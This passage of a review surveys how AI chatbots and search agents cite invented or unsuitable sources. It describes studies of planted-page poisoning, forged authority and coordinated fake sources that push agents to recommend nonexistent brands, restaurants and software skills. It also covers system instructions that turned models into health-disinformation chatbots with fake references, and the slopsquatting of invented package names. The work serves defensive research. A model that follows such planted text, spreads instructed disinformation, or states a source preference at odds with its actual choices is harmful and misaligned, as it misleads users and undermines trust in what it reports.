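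Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported much larger numbers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before journals review them, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some titles were impossible to find even before chatbots arrived, because of misprints or gaps in the indexes, so they counted only the rise above that earlier share. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. If the trend held to December, there were about 147,000 invented references in these collections in 2025.

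The two audits found very different rates. PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so 0.27% means roughly one invented reference for every seven papers, while the *Lancet* audit found one affected paper in 458 that year. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number and confirmed the inventions by hand, which must miss many. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured could include other changes since 2022, such as more references to obscure reports. The *Lancet* count is the safer minimum, and the true figure is probably well above it.

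Specialists in language models also cite invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

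Zhao and colleagues' data also suggest that most of these authors were careless rather than dishonest. Most of the growth was in papers where no more than a tenth of the references were untraceable, which is what one would expect if authors used a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. If a few fraudsters were mass-producing fake papers, the invented references would be concentrated in a small number of papers. The inventions also tended to credit scholars who were already prominent, whereas a researcher trying to inflate his own citation count would credit himself. SSRN is a partial exception, as the share of papers there with at least half their references untraceable rose by two percentage points. Some of those may be mass-produced, though it's impossible to tell from a reference list what its author intended.

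Invented references tend to survive once they are in a manuscript. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% get past the moderators of arXiv, the largest of the three servers. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85% of those references were still in the published versions. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, then lists some of them as works that other papers have cited. A careful reader who looks up an invented title may therefore find an entry and conclude that the paper exists.

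### Inventing references on purpose

A deceiver can also instruct a model to invent references. Modi, Menz and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion Into Health Disinformation Chatbots*, a 2025 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Developers can customise a chatbot with instructions that its users never see. The researchers used these to tell five models to give false health answers in a scientific style, with references. They then asked each model ten health questions, twice.

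Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times out of 20. The false claims included a link between vaccines and autism and the idea that HIV spreads through the air. The references made these claims look like medical research findings.

All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The study also didn't test whether anyone believed the answers. Still, it shows why better grading can't solve the whole problem. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" helps when the model is unsure, but these models were following instructions from someone who wanted false references.

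### When someone registers the invention

An invented journal article is hard to exploit, because nobody can easily add a paper to an old issue of a journal. An invented name is easier to exploit if anyone can register it for a small fee or for nothing. Software packages are the best-studied example. Programmers download these packages of ready-made code by name from public registries, where anyone may register a name that isn't taken. If a chatbot's code calls for a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. In an attack called slopsquatting, a criminal registers that name first, so the same command installs the criminal's code.

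The attack works only if models invent the same name repeatedly, since a name that comes up once is not worth registering. Spracklen and colleagues tested this in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025) with 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers then ran 500 of the requests that had produced an invented name ten more times each. In 39% of cases the name never came back, but in 43% it came back every time, which makes it stable enough for an attacker to find and register.

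In 2024 Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, reported that he had published an empty package under an invented name that chatbots kept recommending, and that it drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months. This demonstrated the risk, but it was not an attack. Real attacks may be hard to recognise because criminals have long registered misspellings of popular package names to catch typing mistakes. The name of a malicious package doesn't reveal whether its creator got the idea from a chatbot.

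Models also invent addresses for login pages, which puts users at risk. In July 2025 the security company Netcraft reported that it had asked models of the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The answers contained 97 web domains. The brands owned 64 of them, and unrelated businesses owned five. The other 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and a criminal could have bought at least some of them and used them to collect passwords.

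Netcraft did find one live scam page. When asked for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo, Perplexity put a fake page, hosted on Google's free website builder, at the top of its answer. Perplexity had found the page through search rather than inventing its address.

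## Laboratory tests of which sources models believe

Perplexity relied on a fake Wells Fargo page when better pages existed. Outsiders can't easily study such choices in a live product, because they don't control what the search returns. In a laboratory, researchers give a model pages they have chosen, change one thing, such as who wrote a page or how many pages agree, and record whether the answer changes.

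### When two sources disagree

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early test of this kind on five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model read two web passages that gave opposite answers to a contentious question, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, and had to answer yes or no. The researchers then edited the passages to see which changes made the models more likely to adopt a passage's answer. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone didn't help and sometimes hurt. Tying a passage more closely to the question helped, even when the edits added no evidence.

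Search engines also rank pages by how well they match the question, so a deceiver who writes a page to match it could make the page both rank higher and be more likely to be believed by the model. But these models are long obsolete, and even in 2023 GPT-4 did not share the others' tendency to side with the passage closer to the question. The models also never saw the passages' web addresses, so the test couldn't show whether they would favour a government website over a blog.

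*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which sources 13 open-weight models prefer. Anyone can download and run such models. The researchers invented all the facts, so that no model could know the right answer, and all the sources, so that no real newspaper's reputation could affect the result. In each test, they showed a model two small tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as the nationality of a woman called Sarah Kim, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs and attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user with a name like @GrantedMortal7505.

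They measured a model's preference by comparing its choice with and without the sources:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, perhaps because it tends to pick the first table. If attributing table A to a civil registry and table B to a social media user raises the probability to 70%, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the original 55% removes any bias toward the first table, and the researchers also ran every pair in both orders.

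All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, then private people and social media users. Eleven of them ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Within a type, the models favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

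That order is reasonable for many questions, including our traveller's, since an aviation regulator is more likely than a stranger on a forum to have the right number for Aldermere Air. But the models saw only a label, which anyone can write. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared attributing the same wrong answer to a "verified source" with attributing it to a user who claimed to be an expert. The "verified source" label caused more wrong answers in the models whose results the paper shows.

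The order was also easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media claim that appeared in one of three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One copy of the table, with both users named above it | 6.2 |

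Every model switched to the social media version when it appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user, but stayed with the government's version when a single social media copy carried two names. A careful reader would give more weight to a second person than to a second copy. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the government label gave an advantage of only 3.4 points over social media, while repetition moved the result by 33.2 points.

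People also tend to rate a statement as truer after hearing it twice, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B rated repeated statements as truer but GPT-5 nano did not.

Sarah Kim has no real nationality for a model to identify, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the source test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, whether or not the tables had sources. Kalai and colleagues would expect this guessing, which happened even though the models had been given the conflicting evidence.

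Schuster and colleagues also asked models directly which sources they consider credible, across 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types. In 139 of them, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its choices, but more strongly, while in 38 it stated the opposite preference. A company that asks its chatbot whether it trusts anonymous posts could therefore get a reassuring answer that doesn't match what the chatbot does.

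These tests are deliberately artificial. The models chose between two equally plausible facts by answering with a single letter, with no chance to reason or search. All are open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 72 billion parameters. The results are better evidence that source labels and repetition can each affect an answer than of how large the effects are in a current chatbot.

### True pages that answer a different question

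An accurate page can also mislead a model. Suppose Aldermere publishes a phone number for lost luggage but none for refunds. A fact-checker would pass a page that lists the luggage number, but a chatbot would be wrong to give that number for refunds.

In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models that search in several steps: Tongyi DeepResearch, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They took 100 questions from each of four standard tests and wrote a close variant of each question with a different answer. They then let the models also search pages that correctly answered the variants. In one example, a model was asked for the official Best Picture winner at an Oscars ceremony where the presenters first announced the wrong film. The model found a true statement about the film announced first and gave that title.

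Over the 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Tongyi DeepResearch had the worst result, on a test called xbench, where its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 52.0% and it gave the variant's answer 27% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same questions. Snippets from the added pages appeared in both models' search results every time the researchers checked, but Tongyi opened at least one of the pages in 74 of 100 runs, while Gemini did so in only two.

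In one combination, the extra pages raised Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp+, a test of hard multi-step searches, from 43.0% to 52.3%, in part because it could use the neighbouring fact as a clue. Filtering out such pages is therefore an awkward fix, since the same true page can help one model and mislead another. A seller could also exploit the problem while appearing honest, because an accurate page about a product that almost meets a buyer's requirements could win a recommendation from a model that doesn't check the last requirement.

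### Invented products in simulated search

Deceivers usually want the model to repeat something false, and for that they need a planted page, which is a page published for AI systems to use as a source. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated such pages in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They wrote 44 questions whose answers might recommend a product or service, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They saved real Google results for the questions and replaced one or three of the ten with pages that promoted an invented brand. Thirteen models from eight developers then searched and answered the questions.

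An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the brand, and the attack success rate is the share of cases in which that happened. In 572 runs without planted pages, no answer recommended it. The researchers tried five kinds of manipulation:

- Hidden text, which a program can read but a visitor to the page can't see. It succeeded 0.3% of the time when it gave the model instructions and 2.4% when it made factual claims.
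- A misleading snippet, in which the summary in the search results promotes the brand but the page itself does not (1.2%).
- Forged authority, in which one page appears to come from an institution or an expert (14.2%).
- Apparent agreement, in which three pages of different types each support the brand without mentioning one another (24.8%).
- Authority and agreement combined, in which three pages also cite one another (37.2%).

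The low success rates for hidden text are only partly reassuring. Developers have trained models to ignore instructions in web pages, and the models mostly did, but a page can also mislead a model by supplying false evidence. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time, while hidden claims in the same place succeeded 18.2% of the time.

The differences between models were even larger than those between methods. The table shows attack success rates for some of the 13, in percent.

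| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Apparent agreement | Combined, with cross-citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
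| Average of all 13 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 |

Each model faced 264 attacks, so a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of about 1%. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the first drafts of the planted pages and graded the answers, which might have helped its score. It probably didn't help much. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a sample of the pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's results changed, and Claude's grades for a sample of answers matched GPT-5.4-mini's.

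The two safest models seem to have resisted the planted pages in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged them as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched less, 1.4 times per question compared with Claude's 2.3, and apparently relied more on its training data. That works for password managers, which the data must have covered at length, but it should work badly for anything new.

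A smaller test supports this. OpenClaw is an AI assistant to which users can add downloadable "skills". Chen and colleagues asked for skills to handle ten tasks, and for each task they planted three pages that agreed about an invented skill. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. In a wider test on three such assistants, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18 invented skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none in either test, but even without planted pages it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills in eight of the ten cases and gave no useful answer in any of them. So GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8% depends at least as much on the 44 questions as on the model.

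The success rate of combined attacks also varied by subject. They succeeded in 66% of consumer technology cases, 42% of legal ones, 23% of health ones and 18% of financial ones. Being fooled in nearly one in four health cases is still a poor result for medical advice.

An attack can also influence an answer without winning a recommendation. The graders scored each answer from 0, if it matched the correct reference answer, to 1, if it gave the attacker everything they wanted. In 15% of failed combined attacks, the answer still scored at least 0.3 higher than the same model's answer without planted pages. Some of these shifts are presumably chance, since answers vary from run to run. But the figure for failed hidden-text attacks was only about 2.5%, so chance probably doesn't explain most of them.

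### Extra copies and extra sources

The averages for forged authority and apparent agreement are not quite comparable, because the first method used one planted page and the second used three. Chen and colleagues therefore varied the number of pages in tests on Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages appeared to come from different sources, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Showing the same institutional page two or three times made almost no difference. Placing the planted pages at the top, middle or bottom of the results also made little difference.

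A likely explanation is that an exact repeat is easy to recognise as the same page, while a review, a news story and a forum post look like three independent sources. The model seems to have counted them separately, though one author wrote them all, as with the five pages that gave the same refund number.

Schuster and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, since an exact repeat from one user swayed their models almost as much as a second user did. Both studies found that separate texts making the same claim persuade better than one, which is the finding most useful to a deceiver. They conflict only over exact copies, and differences between the tests could explain that. Schuster's models picked a letter to choose between two equally plausible facts, so a slight influence could decide the answer. Gemini 3 Flash had at least seven genuine results to read and wrote a full answer. The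 studies also used different models, and some models respond to repetition while others don't. Nobody has run both tests on the same models, so this explanation remains a guess.

It is also unclear whether the rise to 77% came from the number of sources or the amount of text, because three different pages contain more material about the brand than one. Schuster and colleagues separated the two by putting two names on a single table, and the extra name had little effect. Chen and colleagues did not run an equivalent test.

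Copies of a false claim can also push the right page out of the search results. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) gave search agents questions that a particular Wikipedia passage could settle, then added reworded copies of a false claim to the text they searched. One copy overturned 29–48% of the answers that four agents had previously got right, and eight copies overturned 58–66%. The correct passage was still available, but each search returned only three passages, so the copies could fill all three places. The agents also stopped searching sooner once they had a plausible answer. One agent, Search-R1, went from 2.5 searches per question to 1.9.

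When the agents retrieved the correct passage, eight copies misled them no more than one did. They gave the false answer 25–34% of the time, compared with 70–85% when they missed the passage. Part of that gap may exist because agents find the right passage more often on easy questions. But the gap suggests that our traveller's chatbot would be much safer if it read Aldermere's own contact page, however many forum posts contradicted it. An invented brand is a data void, meaning that no accurate page exists to contradict the planted ones. That may be why extra sources worked so well on Gemini 3 Flash.

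Other tests disagree about how much extra pages add:

- *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports that simulated agents accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98% when five or more were.
- Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, compared three reports from one publisher with three from several publishers, all resting on the same unsupported claim. The small model Qwen3-4B wrongly treated the claim as verified in 75.0% and 78.3% of cases, a difference that could easily be chance.
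- Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested seven deep-research systems, including Google's. One misleading document raised the share of reports that adopted a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%, but further documents brought no consistent increase.

In the tests where the error rate started near 80% or 90%, extra sources could not raise it much. That can't explain the result of Zhu and colleagues, whose systems still rejected the false conclusion almost half the time. Perhaps an agent that finds a reason to reject one document rejects the next for the same reason. The first false page usually did more damage than any later one, so a deceiver may not need many.

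Zhu and colleagues also found that some models could identify a false document when checking it was their only task, but often didn't when they were writing a report. Before the test, five models with search tools checked every document and classified it as misleading. Three of those models then powered the open research systems that adopted the false conclusions.

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on planted pages supporting one false claim. They kept the number of pages fixed but made the apparent support more elaborate, from a bare assertion to a page with ratings, certificates and test reports. As the support grew more elaborate, the agents became worse at recognising the evidence as unreliable.

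Asking several models instead of one doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same pages. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), a group of agents shared one feed of information. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they voted and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

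### One sentence on a page that agents already read

Chen and colleagues put the planted pages directly into the search results. A real deceiver has to get them to appear there, which is hard for a new website. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that deep-research agents retrieve the same editable pages for different questions. They tested a shortcut in which the deceiver adds a sentence to one of those pages instead of promoting a new one.

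The 176 questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel a Comcast subscription. For each of the three open agents, at least ten topics had an editable page that the agent retrieved for more than one question. An agent called STORM retrieved 48 such pages for the Comcast questions, but only one for the questions about weight-loss supplements.

The researchers' software intercepted search results on their way to the agent and, when a chosen page came up, added about 13 words to its snippet, leaving the real web unchanged. In one run, the question was about Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas, and the words added to a Reddit page's snippet praised Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist. The agent, Co-STORM, recommended some real restaurants and then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended", with a link to the Reddit page. The phrase suggests that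 many diners like the restaurant, but its only source was a sentence from one supposed Reddit user.

Two things have to happen before a report names the planted restaurant. The search must return the altered page, which the researchers call exposure, and the agent must then use what it has read:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

The formula needs no further term because no report named a planted business unless the agent had received the altered text. For Co-STORM, exposure was 60.6% and mention given exposure was 50.6%, so about 0.606 × 0.506 = 30.7% of all reports named the business. These are the results for all three agents when the researchers altered one page per topic, in percent:

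| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention, all reports | Citation of the altered page, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 | 60.6 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 | 55.2 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 | 34.4 |

The best-known figure from this study, 38–51%, is how often reports mentioned the planted business when the search engine had returned the altered snippet. The individual rates were 37.8%, 48.6% and 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues' introduction matches these results, but in the abstract they describe the figure as the share of reports that cite the planted text. Across all reports, 22–37% named the planted business and 34–61% cited the altered page. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), repeats the abstract's description.

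The same confusion affects a second figure in the abstract, 30–53%, from a test in which the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of snippets. This is again the rate of mention when the agents had been exposed to the planted passage. The share of all reports with a mention was 18–31%, which is still striking because the passage made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved.

Separating the two factors also shows why some topics are safer than others. Questions about supplements were almost never affected in the main test because the same editable pages rarely came up twice. For cryptocurrency questions, the agents often received the altered text but named the invented coin in no more than 30% of those runs, compared with 45–100% for an invented roadside-assistance company. Each of these rates comes from a small number of runs, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more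 sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

After moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation, the researchers tested Co-STORM on 460 more questions, based on posts in such forums. The altered text reached the agent 99 times (21.5%), and 46 of those reports (46.5%) recommended a compound that does not exist, which is 10% of all the questions. Once the agent had read the text, it was misled about as often as before, but the overall rate was lower because the questions were more varied and the text reached the agent less often.

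### Getting the page in front of the model

In these simulations, the same model answers the same question with and without the planted text, so researchers can be fairly sure that the text caused any difference between the answers. They can also test fake medical advice without exposing patients to it.

However, Chen and colleagues made sure that the first search for every question returned the planted pages, which a real deceiver would have to achieve themselves. Their success rates therefore correspond to only the second factor in the formula. If a real deceiver got the pages into one search in 20, the 73% success rate of apparent agreement on Gemini 3 Flash would fall to less than 4%.

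Zhang and colleagues measured how often an agent retrieves a page, but assumed the added sentence would stay on it. On a real forum, a moderator might delete the sentence, or the search engine's snippet might show a different part of the page. They also chose which page to alter after watching the agent's searches. A deceiver who had to guess from an ordinary Google search could easily pick the wrong page, since ChatGPT mostly retrieved other pages in Chen and Koudas's test.

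Commercial products may differ greatly in exposure. When Zhang and colleagues put their 176 questions to two of them, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations led to user-generated content, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. The researchers never attacked either product, because they couldn't intercept its searches and refused to post false text on the real web. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies in this area and found none that tested such an attack on a commercial product from start to finish, which would require publishing on the real web.

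The Cornell Tech attacks also used GPT-4o-mini, which was already old, and Chen and colleagues tested models that came before Gemini 4 and GPT-6. Newer models may well resist better, especially if their developers train them on attacks like these, but the results so far don't show steady progress. Attacks succeeded less often overall against Gemini 3.5 Flash than against Gemini 3 Flash, but the combined attack fooled Gemini 3.5 Flash in 75% of cases, compared with 66% for Gemini 3 Flash. All three groups tried countermeasures, from warnings to extra training, but these either reduced the problem without removing it or made the answers worse.

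## Audits of the pages that AI search tools cite

Researchers audit AI search tools by asking deployed products ordinary questions and grading the cited sources. Unlike in the laboratory attacks, the researchers don't supply the bad pages, and nobody is known to be attacking.

One of the largest audits is CiteTrace, the dataset Seo and colleagues used to separate fidelity from suitability. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put 11,200 questions to ten models from five companies and instructed each model to search the web. The questions were titles of posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, with 400 from each of 28 communities on subjects such as medicine, law, home repair and programming. The models' 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, grade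 the 761,495 citations they could check. Of these, 30.6% failed on fidelity and 27.1% came from an unsuitable kind of source.

### Which kinds of pages the models cited

Of the citations, 29.2% were to blogs and social media, 21.1% to company websites, 17.5% to official bodies, 13.5% to wikis and forums, 9.9% to news outlets and 8.8% to research papers.

Seo and colleagues score the suitability of cited pages most strictly in medicine and law, where official and research pages get 5 points out of 5, news 3, company pages 2, and blogs and forums 1. A score of 1 or 2 is a failure. A blog about cooking gets 4, and a programming forum gets 5 because programmers rely on such forums. In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations failed, compared with 21.1% in other subjects. Some of that gap exists because the scoring is stricter in those three subjects.

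In one failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog to explain why people should avoid exercise after donating blood. It copied the blog's warning about dizziness and fainting almost word for word. The warning may well be right, but a company that sells workouts is a poor authority on it.

For travel questions, a forum gets 4 points and a company page gets 3, so the stranger's post with the false Aldermere number would score higher for type of source than the airline's own contact page. Only the separate score for purpose would count against the post, because discussion pages score low when the question asks for a plain fact.

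### What counts as unfaithful

Seo and colleagues write that 30.6% of citations "distort their sources", but in most of these cases the grader could not find the claim on the page at all:

| Grader's verdict on the cited page | Share of citations (%) | Counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the claim | 61.2 | No |
| It supports only a weaker or narrower claim | 7.1 | No |
| It contradicts the claim | 1.1 | No |
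| It has related material, but in a different context | 6.1 | Yes |
| It does not contain the claim | 24.5 | Yes |

Oddly, a citation passes if the page contradicts the claim. If the overstated and contradicted claims counted too, 38.8% of citations would fail.

The grader may also have been too strict. In one example, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths. The grader judged the claim fabricated, and Seo and colleagues agree, since 99.4% appears nowhere on the page. But 921,000 divided by 146.6 million is 0.63%, so the page's numbers do imply 99.4%. GPT-5 would have done better to show the calculation, but a reader who checked the source would not have been misled about the death rate. It is unclear how many of GPT-5's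 other failures are like this.

### Faithful models with worse sources

The models that cited the most suitable sources tended to be the least faithful to them. The table shows percentages of each model's citations, except for the last column, which shows the percentage of answers with at least one citation that failed on fidelity, suitability or purpose.

| Model | Unfaithful | Unsuitable | From official bodies | From blogs and social media | Answers with a failed citation |
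|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 41.8 | 5.3 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9 | 14.2 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 89.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6 | 24.6 | 19.3 | 26.0 | 96.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 40.5 | 24.8 | 19.8 | 26.7 | 95.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 34.1 | 30.0 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1 | 30.1 | 12.3 | 32.9 | 94.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3 | 30.1 | 12.8 | 31.8 | 71.3 |
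| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0 | 31.5 | 13.3 | 36.2 | 79.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1 | 31.7 | 11.8 | 34.5 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 33.5 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 82.7 |

GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official bodies, which explains its low rate of unsuitable sources. Perhaps official sources are harder to cite faithfully, though. A blogger often writes a post to answer one question in plain words, which a model can repeat, while an official page may give only the figures, so the model has to infer the answer from them, as in the Covid-19 example.

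The gap between GPT-5 and Claude may also come from how the researchers collected the sentences they tested. For OpenAI, xAI (the maker of Grok) and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each link. The first of the two may be based on a different source, so the grader could find a failure where none exists. For Claude, they used a field called "cited_text", which holds up to 150 characters of the cited content, according to Anthropic's documentation page *web search tool*. If those are the source's words rather than Claude's, the grader was comparing a page with an extract from the same page, which is a very easy test to pass. The near-identical wording in the blood donation example fits this explanation. Claude's 12–13% is therefore weak evidence that Claude describes its sources accurately.

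The trade-off doesn't depend entirely on Claude, because among the other eight models, those with fewer unsuitable sources still tended to have more unfaithful citations. But those eight come from only four companies, and the two with the most suitable sources are both from OpenAI, so the pattern could reflect a few companies' practices.

### How much depends on the company

Seo and colleagues report that, across ten models' average scores for citation quality, differences between companies explain 88% of the variance in fidelity and 96% in suitability. The rest is between models from the same company. These percentages describe only differences between the models' averages, so they don't show that choosing the right company would solve most of the problem.

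Most of the variation in fidelity and suitability is among citations from the same model. The choice of model explains only about 9% of the variation in fidelity between single citations, and about 4% of the variation in suitability. The company accounts for 88% of the variation between models in fidelity and 96% in suitability, so it explains about 8% and 4% of the total variation. Switching companies therefore changes a user's odds of getting a good citation somewhat, but every company's models give both good and bad ones.

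Seo and colleagues suspect that each company's search system determines which kinds of sources its models cite. The results for Perplexity's two models support this. The reasoning model had far fewer unfaithful citations than the ordinary one, 18.0% against 34.1%, but about as many unsuitable ones. The results for OpenAI's two models fit less well, since GPT-5 mini had nearly twice GPT-5's rate of unsuitable sources, although the researchers treat them as sharing one search system. Models from one company probably also share much of their training, and an outsider who can't swap the search systems can't separate the effects of search from those of training.

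### One bad citation in an answer

Seo and colleagues found that the share of answers with at least one misleading citation ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning. They give the maximum as 96% of users in their abstract and as 90% elsewhere in the paper, but their results support 96% of answers.

These shares depend heavily on how many sources a model cites. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet had similar failure rates per citation, but Haiku averaged 5.3 gradable citations per answer and Sonnet 12.7, so each Sonnet answer had more chances to include one that failed. An answer that cites one weak blog among a dozen good sources also counts the same as an answer that relies on the blog alone, so the 96% doesn't measure how many answers would mislead someone.

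### Ratings of whole websites

Checking every cited page is slow, so many researchers look up a rating of the website instead. Media Bias/Fact Check, a common choice, has human reviewers assess news outlets on their record with fact-checkers, their content and their editorial practices. It rates each outlet's political leaning, and rates its factual reporting from "very high" to "very low". NewsGuard, a similar service, has journalists score news sites out of 100 on standards such as correcting errors and disclosing their owners.

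These ratings leave out most of the web. Media Bias/Fact Check covers about 8,000 websites, and *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes it as limited to Western sources. An airline's contact page would normally have no rating. Each rating also applies to a whole site, so a careful article gets the same rating as a careless one on that site, and an honest forum post gets the same rating as a scammer's.

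*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) used these ratings to test four chatbots on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. The study added categories to the ratings, counting government and research sites as credible and social media as mixed. Of the rated sources, 86% were credible for Perplexity, 80% for Qwen Chat, 75% for GPT-4o and 71% for GPT-5. Only 0.7–2.3% had low credibility, and most of the rest fell in between. GPT-4o had the highest rate of low-credibility sources on any subject, at 4.6% for the war in Ukraine.

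Here too, small rates per citation add up over a conversation. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. Perplexity cited about six, and 3.5% of its conversations included at least one. The researchers also worded some requests as if the user already believed the false claim. This raised GPT-4o's rate of citing low-credibility sources from 1.8% to 2.7% but made little difference to the other three.

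This test was easier than it looks because fact-checkers had already published an article about every claim. Between 16% and 35% of the chatbots' citations were to fact-checking sites. The results are weak evidence of how chatbots handle data voids, where no such article exists.

Ceron and colleagues tested models with questions that people had asked chatbots, collected between 2023 and 2025. Of the rated sources that GPT-5.4 retrieved, 76–77% were highly credible, compared with 67–72% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63–70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Many of the other rated sources may have had middling ratings rather than low ones. GPT-5.4 also drew on far fewer websites. For questions that called for analysis or advice, it retrieved pages from 1,338 sites, while Claude retrieved pages from 10,033.

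Searching did not reliably make the answers more accurate. On factual questions, an automatic fact-checker gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.890 without search and 0.896 with it. Claude's score fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini clearly improved, from 0.867 to 0.916. An answer that cites reputable websites is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

Even when AI search tools cite good news sources, they may draw them from a narrow group. Vykopal and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Yang of more than 65,000 answers from AI search tools, in which a few outlets received a large share of the news citations.

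### Does AI search cite worse sources than ordinary search?

On average, AI search does not seem to cite clearly worse sources than ordinary search. Some AI products do better than Google and some do worse, and the ranking depends on what the researchers measure. Most of the audits can't be used to compare the two kinds of search, because Seo and colleagues, Vykopal and colleagues, and Ceron and colleagues did not grade ordinary search results for the same questions.

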